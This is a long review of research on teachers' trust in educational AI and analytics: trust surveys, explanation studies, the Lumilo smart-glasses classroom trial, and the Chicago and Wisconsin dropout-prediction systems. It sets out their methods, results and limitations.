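- how AI advice compares with human advice

Gatongi and colleagues list these eight but also call the result a seven-factor model, so it is unclear which number is right. Only one of the eight is directly about transparency. A teacher who objects to AI because it can't comfort a child would report low trust, and explaining the model would not change that.

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer a group of questions, and it is usually between 0 and 1. For this questionnaire it ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Researchers often want at least 0.7, so some groups of questions were a little weak. Gatongi and colleagues also point out that the sample included only science teachers.

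Gatongi and colleagues combined these 25 questions with 27 about teachers' skills with AI and gave the survey to 121 schoolteachers before and after a two-day workshop. Their version sorts the trust questions into three factors instead of seven or eight, which shows that researchers haven't settled what the parts of trust are. On one of the usual measures, answers to the 52 questions didn't fit the expected groups well enough. The fit was good after the researchers removed 21 questions, but removing questions that fit badly nearly always improves the fit for answers from the same teachers. Giving the shorter version to a new group of teachers would be a better test of it.

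Checking that a trust questionnaire measures one attitude consistently doesn't test the accuracy of any AI system. A teacher who strongly agrees with every statement about trust gets the same high score whether the school's software is right 95% of the time or 55%.

### Raising trust in an automatic grader

Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022), in *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program*, tried to change teachers' attitudes with training. They worked with science teachers and AI-Grader, which assesses students' written answers to open questions in Hebrew. According to Nazaretsky's thesis, AI-Grader is part of a free platform that serves about a thousand science teachers in Israel, and more than a hundred were using AI-Grader or a companion tool that groups students by what they know.

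The training explained how the AI makes decisions, particularly in comparison with human experts, and how it can add to teachers' strengths instead of replacing them. The researchers found that these explanations could reduce teachers' concerns and increase their trust.

The two parts of the training give teachers different reasons to trust the tool. Comparing its grades with those of experts can show teachers where it is reliable. For example, if it agreed with the experts on short factual answers but not on long arguments, a teacher could accept its grades for the short answers and check its grades for the arguments. The assurance that AI won't replace teachers may remove a real fear, but it isn't evidence that the grades are accurate. Both parts would increase the trust teachers report on a questionnaire.

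Other research on teachers and AI also treats distrust as the problem. Wang, Bian and Chen (2024), in *Using explainable AI to unravel classroom dialogue analysis*, start from the concern that teachers will "distrust and underutilize" unexplained models. They examine how explanations affect teachers' trust, acceptance of the technology and mental effort. A teacher who distrusts an inaccurate analysis would score lower on trust and acceptance than one who believes it.

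Surveys help explain which teachers trust AI, though they have the same limitation. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2025), in *What Explains Teachers' Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?*, surveyed 508 schoolteachers in Brazil, Israel, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the United States. They define trust as a teacher's willingness to accept vulnerability by using the technology in everyday teaching. Teachers who understood AI better and felt more able to use it saw more benefits, had fewer concerns and reported more trust. Trust also varied with country and culture, but not with age, gender or level of education.

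This supports the link between understanding and trust in a much larger group than the 41 chemistry teachers. However, the survey can't show which comes first, because teachers who like AI probably spend more time learning about it. The three studies are also not fully independent, since Cukurova and Alexandron co-authored the chemistry study, the AI-Grader study and the survey.

*Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026) reports that teachers generally see both benefits and risks in AI, and that their views vary widely between countries. An explanation that works for teachers in one school system may therefore not work for those in another.

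Missing explanations may not be the main reason teachers resist these systems. *To Advance AI Use in Education, Focus on Understanding Educators* raises the possibility of algorithm aversion, a tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm does better. The learning scientists in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* behaved somewhat like this when they lost trust in conflicting models but not in conflicting teaching assistants.

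Some teachers used a model's reasons to choose how to help a student even though they did not particularly trust the model. Trust ratings can therefore be a poor guide to what people do.

### A dashboard that made teachers more confident

Researchers in Estonia tested how teachers respond to much simpler information about group work. Their dashboard used microphones and a shared document's log to show how long each student had spoken, who had spoken after whom and how much each had typed. Teachers could understand these measures without a separate tool to explain them.

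The researchers showed 21 upper-secondary teachers an eight-minute video made from a 30-minute biology task, in which one group wrote a code of ethics for growing genetically modified crops. Each teacher judged who was dominating, who was passive and whether the group was working effectively, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they saw the dashboard and answered again. This is a vignette study, in which people respond to a realistic case without dealing with it in real life.

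| Judgement | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Who was dominating | 4.10 | 4.52 |
| Who was passive | 4.19 | 4.52 |
| Whether the group was effective | 4.00 | 4.29 |

The first two increases were statistically significant, though the second only barely. The teachers also agreed more with each other about whether the group was effective, with a kappa of 0.49 instead of 0.36. But they had all just looked at the same charts, so they would have agreed more even if the charts had been wrong. The researchers did not report whether the teachers' answers became more accurate.

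The researchers warned the teachers that background noise could have affected the dashboard's results. On average, the teachers rated how well the dashboard reflected reality at 69 out of 100, with ratings from 40 to 90. They trusted the writing logs more than the audio, which is sensible because background noise doesn't affect a log of typed characters. This is some evidence that plainly warning the teachers about a weakness, which many explanations fail to do, helped them calibrate their trust. One teacher would not use the dashboard in class until it was 90% accurate.

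A disagreement about one student shows how hard calibration can be. The charts indicated that student 4 had talked a great deal, but several teachers had seen the student sitting silently. One teacher with almost 40 years' experience accepted the chart, while a less experienced colleague trusted the video. Either could have been right, because the video left out 22 minutes in which the student may have talked, and the microphones may have picked up someone else's voice.

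Nineteen of the 21 teachers found the dashboard useful, and 19 said they would act on it. Eleven would speak to the passive student or to the whole group, and others would rearrange groups or move closer to watch. The teachers were volunteers responding to an imaginary lesson, and they were watching a single group. A real class may have six groups, and a teacher who speaks to one has to leave the others alone.

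The researchers also suggest that new information may make teachers less likely to act. Six of the seven teachers who described no specific step during the lesson had learned something new from the dashboard, but so had 14 of the 21 teachers overall. If learning something new were unrelated to acting, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in five. The idea is plausible, since a teacher who has just discovered a problem may not know what to do about it, but these numbers barely support it.

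Ten teachers said they might use the dashboard for assessment, and five of them would use it as a basis for grades. Four of those five had less experience. The numbers are again too small to generalize from, but the teachers' reasons are a concern. Some saw the charts as objective evidence they could show to students. Speaking time objectively measures how long someone spoke, but not how much they contributed.

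*Explainability in Predictive Learning Dashboards*, a 2026 review of 22 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found a gap between technical explainability and usefulness for teaching. It assesses dashboards on how transparent the algorithm is, whether the explanation makes sense in teaching terms, whether it serves a goal, and how much the user can control. A dashboard with SHAP values for every feature could do well on transparency and badly on the other three. This finding fits the result from chemistry and also explains why teachers liked the Estonian dashboard, since speaking time is a fact about a lesson. But the fact that teachers like a dashboard is not evidence that its information is correct.

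### More trust and more mistakes

Teachers can trust a system too much and accept its wrong outputs (over-reliance), or trust it too little and reject its correct ones (under-reliance). To measure either, researchers need cases with known answers, some of which the system gets wrong.

Suppose three teachers each review the same 100 alerts, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. A teacher makes a mistake by accepting a wrong alert or rejecting a right one.

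| Teacher | Right alerts accepted | Wrong alerts accepted | Total accepted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Accepts four in five, whatever their quality | 64 | 16 | 80 | 32 |
| Checks each alert carefully | 76 | 4 | 80 | 8 |

The last two teachers accept the same number of alerts and might give the same answers on a trust questionnaire, but one makes four times as many mistakes as the other. If a persuasive explanation leads the careful teacher to accept ten more alerts, three right and seven wrong, that teacher's accepted alerts rise from 80 to 90 and mistakes rise from 8 to 12.

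Higher trust would help the second teacher, who would make only 20 mistakes by accepting everything. More trust can therefore help when the system is usually right and the teacher can't tell good alerts from bad ones. But in that case the teacher's judgement adds nothing, even though schools usually justify these systems by promising that a teacher has the final word. The argument also fails for a less accurate system. Only about 31% of the flags from the 13 gaming rules were right, so a teacher who accepted all of them would wrongly suspect about seven in every ten flagged students.

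Few experiments test how teachers respond to a faulty system. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery Shape Student Desires* (2024) cites one by Szymanski and colleagues, who used an AI that writes distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. When the AI performed poorly, teachers preferred to rely on their own expertise instead of its explanations. That is encouraging, but teachers can easily see that an option is silly, whereas they may have no independent information to check a system's report that a student lost attention during a lesson three days ago.

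Studies with other participants are less encouraging. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reviews several. In one, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), people did tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and the combined performance was no better than when people saw only the answer. In an experiment on classifying images, people also copied the model more often when they saw explanations, including when it was wrong.

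Bad explanations can also do lasting harm. Truss and colleagues describe research in which people received correct advice with an incorrect explanation and kept using the faulty reasoning after they stopped working with the AI. A teacher might similarly learn from a SHAP chart that attempting many problems is a bad sign, and still believe it after the school has dropped the software.

A meta-analysis that Truss and colleagues cite found that explanations improve people's performance overall, though the effect seems to depend on the type of explanation, the task and the user's expertise. In another study, heatmaps that marked suspicious areas of a circuit board raised factory inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The inspectors could look at the marked component and decide whether it was faulty. A teacher could similarly watch a flagged clip of a group discussion and judge what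 it shows.

Some designs reduce over-reliance by making people think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested techniques such as asking people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's. People accepted fewer wrong answers than they did with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A school that chose a dashboard based on teachers' preferences could therefore pick the one that leads to the most mistakes.

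*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that trust depends on what people believe about a system's competence and reliability, so it does not follow automatically from performance. Accuracy figures from a school's own students might help teachers calibrate their trust, especially if broken down by kind of case. A teacher who knew that inactivity alerts were right nine times in ten and boredom alerts half the time could treat them differently without understanding either model.

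### Explanations written by a language model

Teachers find statistical explanations hard to read, so a developer might ask a language model to put the explanations into words. Truss and colleagues tested this idea in August 2026 with 128 people recruited online, but they did not specifically recruit teachers. They used seven scenarios, each with a chart from a method such as LIME or SHAP. The scenarios included predicting heart attacks, credit risk and demand for rental bikes, and none came from education.

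The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received an image of each chart and information about the task and the prediction model. It then wrote a short text explaining what the system does, how to read the chart and what the chart shows in this case. Every participant saw all seven scenarios with the text and all seven without it, in one order or the other. After each scenario, they rated from 1 to 5 their agreement that they understood how the prediction model works and that they trusted its prediction.

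| Rating | Chart only | Chart and text | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

The gains in understanding and trust were both highly significant. Understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and trust rose significantly in six. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the checks for attention and honesty, but their gains were about the same as the full group's.

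Truss and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gain in trust came through understanding. The text raised the average understanding rating by 0.351 points. People whose understanding rating rose by one point more than average tended to raise their trust rating by 0.682 points more. Multiplying the two gives 0.239, about 94% of the gain in trust. This looks like strong support for the theory, also used in the chemistry study, that explanations work through understanding.

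But the ratings record a feeling of understanding, and nobody tested whether participants understood more. Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have helped people understand the charts or only created an illusion of understanding by sounding logical. The calculated result would be the same in either case, because a person who finds a text reassuring will probably raise both ratings together.

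Some details of the experiment make the second possibility hard to dismiss. The researchers instructed the language model to end with how the system helps real users and to include any improvements in accuracy. Its text for the circuit-board scenario ended with the inspectors' figures, including the rise to 96.3%. That scenario had the largest gain in understanding, 0.53 points. The figures are a fair reason to trust the heatmaps, but they don't explain how the model works, and people who saw only the chart did not see them.

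Participants also spent only about 5% longer on a page when it included the text, which could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time in working out the chart, or many may have skimmed it. In an earlier test with 63 other people, Truss and colleagues used texts from the much older model GPT-4o, and the gains were at least as large (0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust). The comparison is rough because the two groups were different, but it gives no sign that texts from a better model get higher ratings.

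People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most on both ratings. They had the most to learn but were also the least able to notice a mistake in the text. Most teachers would probably be in this group.

Truss and colleagues point out that a written explanation of a chart can be wrong because the chart misrepresents the model or because the language model misreads the chart. LIME and SHAP gave conflicting explanations of the networks at EPFL, and a language model shown only one of the charts could not detect the conflict. It could presumably write just as fluently about a corrupted chart.

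Truss and colleagues recommend that developers of high-stakes systems also use comprehension checks, tasks in which people look for errors, and records of how much people rely on the output. Researchers could run such a test with teachers using the algebra clips, which already have an expert's labels, and the 13 rules, which give a faithful reason for each flag. They could show teachers a mixture of correct and incorrect flags, include the reasons for half the teachers, and count how many flags of each kind each group accepts. If the reasons led teachers to accept more flags of both kinds, they would be raising trust without helping teachers tell correct flags from incorrect ones.

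## Live alerts for teachers in the classroom

A teacher's opinion of an explanation can't show whether it helps students learn. In 2018 Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University reported a classroom experiment that tested the students. They had built Lumilo, smart glasses that show a teacher symbols floating above students working with tutoring software. In *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, Holstein and Aleven (2021) describe the experiment as the first to show that live data from an AI tutor can help teachers improve learning.

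### What teachers wanted to know

*Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019) describes how the researchers designed Lumilo with teachers. They first asked five middle-school maths teachers what superpowers they would like during lessons with tutoring software. All five wanted to see students' thought processes, and to know who was truly stuck and who was nearly there and needed only a nudge. The teachers thought raised hands were a poor guide, because students often raised them without needing help, while many of those who needed it most stayed quiet.

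Tutoring software usually reports the probability that a student has mastered each skill. Teachers gave this kind of information a low priority because they found it harder to act on than the steps in a student's work. In interviews, ten teachers also asked to know why a student was having a problem, not only what the problem was. Frequent errors, for example, could come from carelessness or from real difficulty, and the teacher would respond differently to each. The teachers complained that earlier reports had mostly covered things they already knew.

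Some of these wishes changed once teachers saw a design. Four of the first five teachers had wanted to know who was making careless errors, but the three teachers who tried an early mock-up all felt very uncomfortable with a computer judging a student's motivation. Teachers also rejected a sketch of a system that would nudge them to move on to another student, but after trying a working prototype, they consistently asked for recommendations. Surveys about imaginary dashboards may therefore be a poor guide to what teachers will want during a lesson.

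### From clicks to symbols

A teacher wearing the finished glasses saw smiley faces, question marks, exclamation points and Zzzs above students' heads, according to The Hechinger Report's *These glasses give teachers superpowers*. The glasses showed smiley faces because teachers had also asked to see who was doing well, so they could praise those students and spot any who found the work too easy.

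The software chose the symbols using only what each student did in the tutor. Most of the alerts describe something a teacher can name:

- An idle alert needs little more than a clock.
- A misuse alert responds to behaviour such as rapid guessing or running through hints, much like the gaming detectors described earlier.
- The struggling alert draws on three signs: a recent error rate above a threshold, avoiding hints, and staying stuck despite using the hints well. Its question mark glowed brighter the longer the student remained stuck.

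The researchers took their detectors from earlier studies and made the thresholds adjustable. To detect unproductive struggle, they tried a simple method, which flags students who keep practising a skill without mastering it, and a more sophisticated statistical method.

Some symbols came with a short text, such as "Abusing hints?". If the teacher selected a symbol, a larger screen showed the skills the student was struggling with and examples of recent mistakes on each. The teacher could also watch the student's work live from across the room.

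If the screen lists "subtracting from both sides" as a weakness and gives an example of a student turning 3x + 5 = 20 into 3x = 25, the teacher can see that the student added 5 on the right instead of subtracting it. Teachers often used such examples to question the software's diagnosis and look for a deeper cause. The examples don't explain how the detector works, but they let a teacher check its conclusion, and would do so equally well if the detector were opaque.

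### Testing alerts in an empty room

Before using Lumilo with students, the researchers replayed recorded lessons in computer labs. Each screen showed the work of one student from a real class at its original speed. A teacher wearing the glasses walked around the otherwise empty room and described what they would do. The researchers gave teachers a short definition of every symbol, including the main features behind it and its default thresholds.

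Teachers compared the alerts with the work on the screens and pointed out detectors that were too sensitive, not sensitive enough or missed something important. The researchers adjusted the detectors, sometimes during a session, and by the last two of the five design sessions teachers rarely disagreed with an alert. Readable definitions probably made the detectors easier to adjust, since teachers can suggest changes to thresholds they know about. But teachers' agreement doesn't show that the alerts picked out the right students.

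The researchers tested this more directly in a second round of six replays, after finalizing the design. Among students with the same pre-test score, teachers spent about 21 seconds less near a student for each standard deviation higher that student later scored on the post-test. This is a noticeable shift, since splitting a 40-minute lesson evenly among 15 students gives each of them 160 seconds. In an earlier study of seven live classes without Lumilo, the researchers found no significant relationship between students' scores and the time teachers spent with them, although the teachers said they tried to concentrate on students they expected to struggle.

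The comparison favours Lumilo because the room was empty. The replayed students couldn't raise their hands, misbehave or call out, so teachers had little to respond to except the screens and the alerts.

### When a black box was acceptable

The replays also showed that teachers wanted different amounts of transparency for different alerts. For alerts about misuse of the software, they wanted to know exactly which actions had triggered the alert so that they could justify it to the student. For alerts about unproductive struggle, they were more open to a "black box" model if it found struggling students earlier.

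It makes sense that teachers would want more explanation for an alert about misuse than for one about struggle. A misuse alert is an accusation, and the student can reasonably ask for the evidence. A struggle alert only sends the teacher over to look, so a false alarm takes up just a few seconds. Only ten teachers took part in these sessions, and Holstein and colleagues inferred the preference from their comments rather than by testing both kinds of alert. Still, it suggests that a school should decide how transparent a model must be based on what the teacher will do with its output.

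A readable alert can also describe a student's behaviour accurately but mislead the teacher about its cause. In one class, Lumilo flagged a student for possible hint abuse, which the teacher thought was out of character. The student was colour-blind and could not tell the tutor's green "correct" signal from its red "incorrect" one, so had come to rely on hints. In another class, an alert led a teacher to an idle student who was playing video games. The teacher asked how the student was feeling, learned about a recent break-up and offered a day off from maths. Even a perfect explanation of the detector would have left out both causes, because the log did not contain them.

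After using Lumilo in class, some teachers wanted more control. One wanted to give feedback when an alert was wrong, and suggested letting students see and contest the software's conclusions about them, with the teacher reviewing each case. Teachers who tried the replays had also wanted to adjust how many alerts they got. Some felt anxious seeing every struggling student at once because they couldn't help everybody, and they expected to be able to handle fewer alerts in a chaotic class than in a calm one.

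### Eighteen classes and three conditions

The experiment involved 343 middle-school students in 18 classes, taught by eight experienced maths teachers in four school districts. Students took a 15-minute test on linear equations, worked with an equation tutor called Lynnette for two lessons, and took another 15-minute test. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions, spreading each teacher's classes across the conditions as far as possible.

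| Condition | What the teacher had |
|---|---|
| No glasses | Nothing extra; the teacher walked around and looked at screens as usual |
| Glasses only | Glasses that could show any student's screen from a distance, with no alerts |
| Full Lumilo | The same view of screens, plus the symbols and the detailed information about each student |

The researchers excluded 57 students who missed at least one day (one in six), leaving 286. Frequent absence is a sign of low engagement, so the results may not apply to some of the students a school worries about most. The researchers used hierarchical linear modelling, which accounts for students in the same class sharing a teacher and a lesson.

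Students learned more when their teachers used full Lumilo than when their teachers had no glasses, or glasses without alerts. The usual tutor lesson, without glasses, is a demanding comparison because earlier research had found that AI tutors improve learning. Holstein and Aleven chart the gains but give no effect sizes, so their account is better evidence for the ranking of the conditions than for how much more maths the students learned.

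Some of the eight teachers can't have tried all three conditions, because that would have taken 24 classes. The teachers also knew which version they were using, and the people who built Lumilo ran the trial. Random assignment still makes the trial much stronger evidence than the ratings and correlations in most of the other studies.

### The effect of being watched

More than half of the gain appeared even with the analytics switched off, according to The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning*. Students worked harder and gamed the tutor less when they saw their teacher wearing the glasses, whether or not the teacher was using them.

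According to the British education magazine Tes (2018), the original paper suggests that students may have been more motivated because they knew their teacher was monitoring them. The glasses without alerts could also have helped by letting the teacher look at any student's screen without walking over. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. If motivation is the main one, the effect might fade as students get used to the glasses, but two lessons are too few to tell.

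A school that installs an engagement detector and sees less gaming might conclude that the detector works, when students are only changing their behavior because they know someone is watching. A trial can guard against this mistake by comparing the full system with glasses that give no alerts, rather than comparing a dashboard with nothing.

The result is also not an argument for surveillance, and Holstein warned against making students feel policed. One student began a lesson "a little afraid" that the teacher would spy on the class, but later said it was "awesome" that the teacher knew when to help. The teachers wanted to keep the most useful alerts private because they feared students would compare themselves with one another.

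### Who gained and why

The alerts mattered most for students with low pre-test scores. With full Lumilo, teachers spent much more time with these students than in either of the other conditions, and the students improved more. Students with high pre-test scores did about as well in all three conditions. Without alerts, whether or not the teacher had glasses, students who already knew more tended to gain more from the tutor. Full Lumilo weakened that pattern and narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students on the final test.

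The glasses alone seem to have raised learning without helping weaker students catch up, and the alerts helped those students in particular. Holstein and colleagues think the change in teachers' attention explains the smaller gap. This is likely, since attention and learning changed for the same group. But the researchers randomised the glasses, not how teachers spent their time, so they can't rule out other explanations, such as better-chosen help during each visit.

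In the pilot lessons, a teacher's visit to a student lasted about 24 seconds on average, and teachers often returned to the same student. They frequently asked a question, such as what the student should do next, or offered encouragement, without explaining the maths. A teacher who did nothing else for 40 minutes could make 100 such visits, or about five per student in a class of 19, the experiment's average class size. In a class of 30, each student would get about three visits, so alerts might matter more, but the teacher would also have more of them to deal with.

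The result doesn't show that alerts work because they are transparent. The full version of Lumilo added the symbols, examples of mistakes and whole-class summaries together, so any of these could have produced the gain. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the idle and misuse alerts, which concern behavioural engagement, from those of the struggling alert, which is mainly about knowledge. No class used an opaque detector with the same symbols, and students might have learned even more if a more complex model had identified those who were struggling earlier.

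A fair test would keep the display the same and change only the detector. A second comparison could give every teacher the same symbols but show the examples of mistakes to only half of them. If the examples improved learning, that would be good evidence for giving teachers reasons they can check. More detail may not always help, though. Holstein and Aleven cite an experiment in which people who could see more of a model's workings became worse at noticing and correcting its errors, apparently because they had too much to take in.

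They also cite research showing that how well people predict an AI's decisions is a limited guide to how well they make real decisions with its help. This is a reason to be cautious about the simulation tests used for the gaming patterns. A teacher might be unable to predict when Lumilo will show a question mark and still help the right student.

### Larger and later trials

The pandemic postponed a large national study of Lumilo, according to The Hechinger Report. In 2024 the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the research arm of the US Department of Education, awarded Aleven's team almost $2 million for a new version (IES, *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning*, 2024). The project runs until June 2027 and includes two randomised classroom experiments.

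The first will compare live information with static information. This matters to schools because a report before the lesson is cheaper than glasses, and the 2018 experiment did not test such a report. The second will compare alerts alone with alerts that come with recommendations. Teachers rejected a sketch of such recommendations but later asked for them. Neither will compare transparent models with opaque ones.

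Human tutors who work alongside AI software also have to decide which students to focus on. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) cites the Lumilo experiment as support for giving struggling students more of a tutor's time. It also notes limited evidence from real classrooms on how well such policies work and on whether tutors should approach struggling students before they ask for help.

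## Dropout warnings in Chicago and Wisconsin

The trial of Lumilo, the teachers' smart glasses, measured learning over two lessons. Researchers often want measures of engagement to predict whether students will drop out of school, a process that takes years. Chicago and Wisconsin have both tried to predict dropout on a large scale. Chicago's public schools use a rule that anyone can apply to a report card. Wisconsin used a statistical model with more than 40 inputs and withdrew it in 2023.

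### Chicago's rule for ninth-graders

Researchers at the University of Chicago developed the Freshman OnTrack indicator in 1999. Allensworth and Easton (2005) set out the exact rule in *The On-Track Indicator as a Predictor of High School Graduation*. A student is on track at the end of ninth grade, the first year of high school, if both of these are true:

- The student has earned at least five full-year course credits, the number Chicago required for promotion to tenth grade.
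- The student has failed no more than one semester of a core subject (English, maths, science or social studies).

Each semester of a course is worth half a credit. Suppose a student takes seven full-year courses and fails both semesters of art and one semester of maths. The student earns 5.5 credits, has one core failure, and is on track. If the student also fails a semester of science, the credits fall to 5, which is still enough, but the second core failure puts the student off track.

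Of the students who entered high school in 1999 and stayed through ninth grade, 81% of those on track graduated within four years, compared with 22% of those off track. If about 60% were on track, as in a later class, the rule classified about 80% of the students correctly, compared with 57% for predicting that everyone would graduate. Its balanced accuracy would be about 79%.

The rule also predicted graduation better than eighth-grade test scores or family background. In the class that entered in 2000, 68% of on-track students who scored in the bottom quarter on those tests graduated, compared with 37% of off-track students who scored in the top quarter.

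A yes-or-no rule discards some information. In the 2000 class, 83% of students with no core failures graduated, compared with 60% of those with one and 44% of those with two. The rule treats the first two groups alike, although their graduation rates differ by 23 points, more than the 16 points between the groups on either side of the cut-off. A model that used the number of failures would rank students better, but a teacher would find it harder to apply from memory.

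### What schools did with the indicator

The final result comes at the end of ninth grade, too late to prevent the failures it reflects. In 2007 the district began giving schools earlier warnings, according to *The Preventable Failure* (Roderick, Kelley-Kemple and colleagues, 2021). Staff could see which new students were likely to struggle, who was missing school, whose grades were poor each quarter, and who would benefit most from the limited places in courses for making up credits.

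Principals decided how to use this information. The To&Through Project's *Ninth Grade On-Track* (2025) describes teams of ninth-grade teachers who compared students' experiences across their classes, and a university-based network whose coaching helped schools use the data.

The indicator doesn't explain why a student is failing. Roderick and colleagues describe one student who missed seventh period every day to pick up a younger brother. Another was failing a French class taught entirely in French because he didn't know that *Devoirs*, written on the board, meant homework. A teacher can find such causes only by asking. But the student, the parents and the teacher all recognise a failing grade, so their conversation can start with the reasons for it.

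### How much of the rise the indicator caused

In Chicago Public Schools, the share of ninth-graders on track to graduate rose from 58% in 2007 to 89% in 2017. The four-year graduation rate rose from 62.2% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2025, according to the To&Through Project's *The Educational Attainment of Chicago Public Schools Students* (2026).

Chicago still uses the indicator, and 86% of ninth-graders were on track in 2024–25, according to the To&Through Project's *2025 High School Milestones for Chicago Public Schools*. That figure may not be comparable with earlier ones, because in 2024 the district tightened the definition to 6.5 credits, which allows at most one failed semester across all courses. A student who failed art and a semester of maths would now be off track.

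Critics argue that the original comparison between on-track and off-track students exaggerates the benefit of getting a student on track. Students who fail in ninth grade may have been losing interest in school for years, so helping them pass a few courses might only delay their dropping out. If every student who got on track gained an on-track student's chance of graduating, the 31-point rise in the on-track rate would have raised the graduation rate by about 18 points. The graduation rate for the corresponding classes rose 16 points when measured from the class of 2010, or 11 points when measured from the class of 2011. These gains are not far from 18 points, but something else could have raised both rates.

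Roderick and colleagues summarise a 2016 study by the same research centre that examined the main alternatives:

- Students were arriving better prepared, but that improvement levelled off after 2007.
- Journalists had found that the district's graduation figures were inflated. The researchers concluded that changes in who was counted could not explain the growth.
- The city had opened many new schools, but the gains were concentrated in traditional high schools.

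The study concluded that the rise in on-track rates was the primary explanation. Roderick and colleagues then compared students who entered before and after the change at 20 schools whose on-track rates had risen sharply within a year or two. This is a reasonable way to look for effects that fade by eleventh grade. However, the schools were chosen because they had improved, and whatever improved them, such as a good new principal, could also have raised graduation in other ways.

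The indicator's developers also belong to the centre that did both studies. The work around the indicator probably caused a substantial part of the rise, but nobody randomly assigned schools to use it, and the exact share is unknown.

### Better grades without better learning

Teachers control the grades that determine whether a student is on track, so a school can raise its on-track rate by turning Fs into Ds. Allensworth and Easton warned against passing students who had not mastered the material. The rate jumped from 59% to 62% in 2002–03, the first year the district held schools accountable for it, and fell to 58% a year later. Pressure on schools is one possible reason for the jump. Another is that the district had made weak pupils in that age group repeat third grade, which moved them into the following class.

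Later evidence is more reassuring. The average score on the ACT, a college-admission test that teachers don't mark, rose from 17.6 in 2006 to 18.9 in 2015, according to the To&Through Project's *Freshman OnTrack*. Some educators had expected it to fall as more struggling students stayed in school. Part of the rise may come from the better-prepared students who entered before 2007. The average also can't show whether the students who narrowly passed learned anything.

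The indicator also still predicts graduation. In the latest figures, 87% of on-track students graduate, compared with 30% of those off track. If schools had simply relabelled failing students as on track, the on-track graduation rate would probably have fallen as the group grew. This check is only partly independent, because lenient grading in later years would also raise graduation rates.

### Wisconsin's model

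Most students who drop out in Wisconsin leave in the last two years of high school, but they typically show signs of losing interest years earlier, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. The department launched the system in 2012 to estimate the probability that each student in grades 6 to 9 would finish high school on time.

The inputs came from the previous school year and included attendance, suspensions, changes of school, and reading and maths scores. The model also used race, gender, disability, family income and facts about the student's classmates, such as their average test scores. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that the department trained new models every year for every grade. Each model combined several methods, such as random forests,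 so nobody could fully trace how it calculated a score.

Schools saw a score from 0 to 100, a margin of error and a risk label, which appeared in green, yellow or red. The margin was about 3 points for nearly everyone, and the threshold was 78.5:

| Label | Condition | Score, if the margin is 3 | Share who graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Score minus margin is above 78.5 | Above 81.5 | Nearly 97% |
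| Moderate risk | The range includes 78.5 | 75.5 to 81.5 | 83% |
| High risk | Score plus margin is below 78.5 | Below 75.5 | Under 70% |

The dashboard also rated attendance, discipline, mobility and test results separately. Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* defines most of these ratings with simple rules, such as a high rating for more than 20 days absent. Staff could act on the ratings, but the ratings didn't explain the score, which also depended on the student's background and school.

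The department told schools that a score of 60 meant 60% of similar students had graduated. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, although students with higher scores did graduate more often.

Many staff had little help using the system. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). The state recommended starting with high-risk students and offered some training. But it set no guidelines on what help to give and kept no systematic record of the help students received, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

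### False alarms and race

Perdomo and colleagues compared the eighth-grade risk scores of about 215,000 students with whether they graduated on time. The AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 estimated in an earlier study. The graduation rates in the table imply that about half of the students who didn't graduate on time had been labeled high-risk.

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. This roughly matches the graduation rate of just under 70% in the high-risk group. Even a perfectly calibrated model would make many such errors, because a student with a 70% chance of graduating falls below the threshold. But a teacher who sees a red label next to a name could easily read it as a prediction of failure.

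The Markup also found that the system was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic students than about White students, and that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were closer to the truth for non-White students. These findings can both hold, because there are two ways to count false alarms. Take two invented groups of 1,000 students:

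| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 850 | 950 |
| Labelled high risk | 200 | 50 |
| Labelled high risk but graduate | 130 | 40 |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 65% | 80% |
| Share of graduates wrongly labelled | 15% | 4% |

A high-risk label is right more often in group A, but students in group A who are going to graduate are almost four times as likely to get one as those in the other group. The table doesn't show which group the system treats worse, because that depends on what the label leads to. Group A is worse off if the label mainly lowers teachers' expectations, but if it brings useful tutoring, students in group A get more of it.

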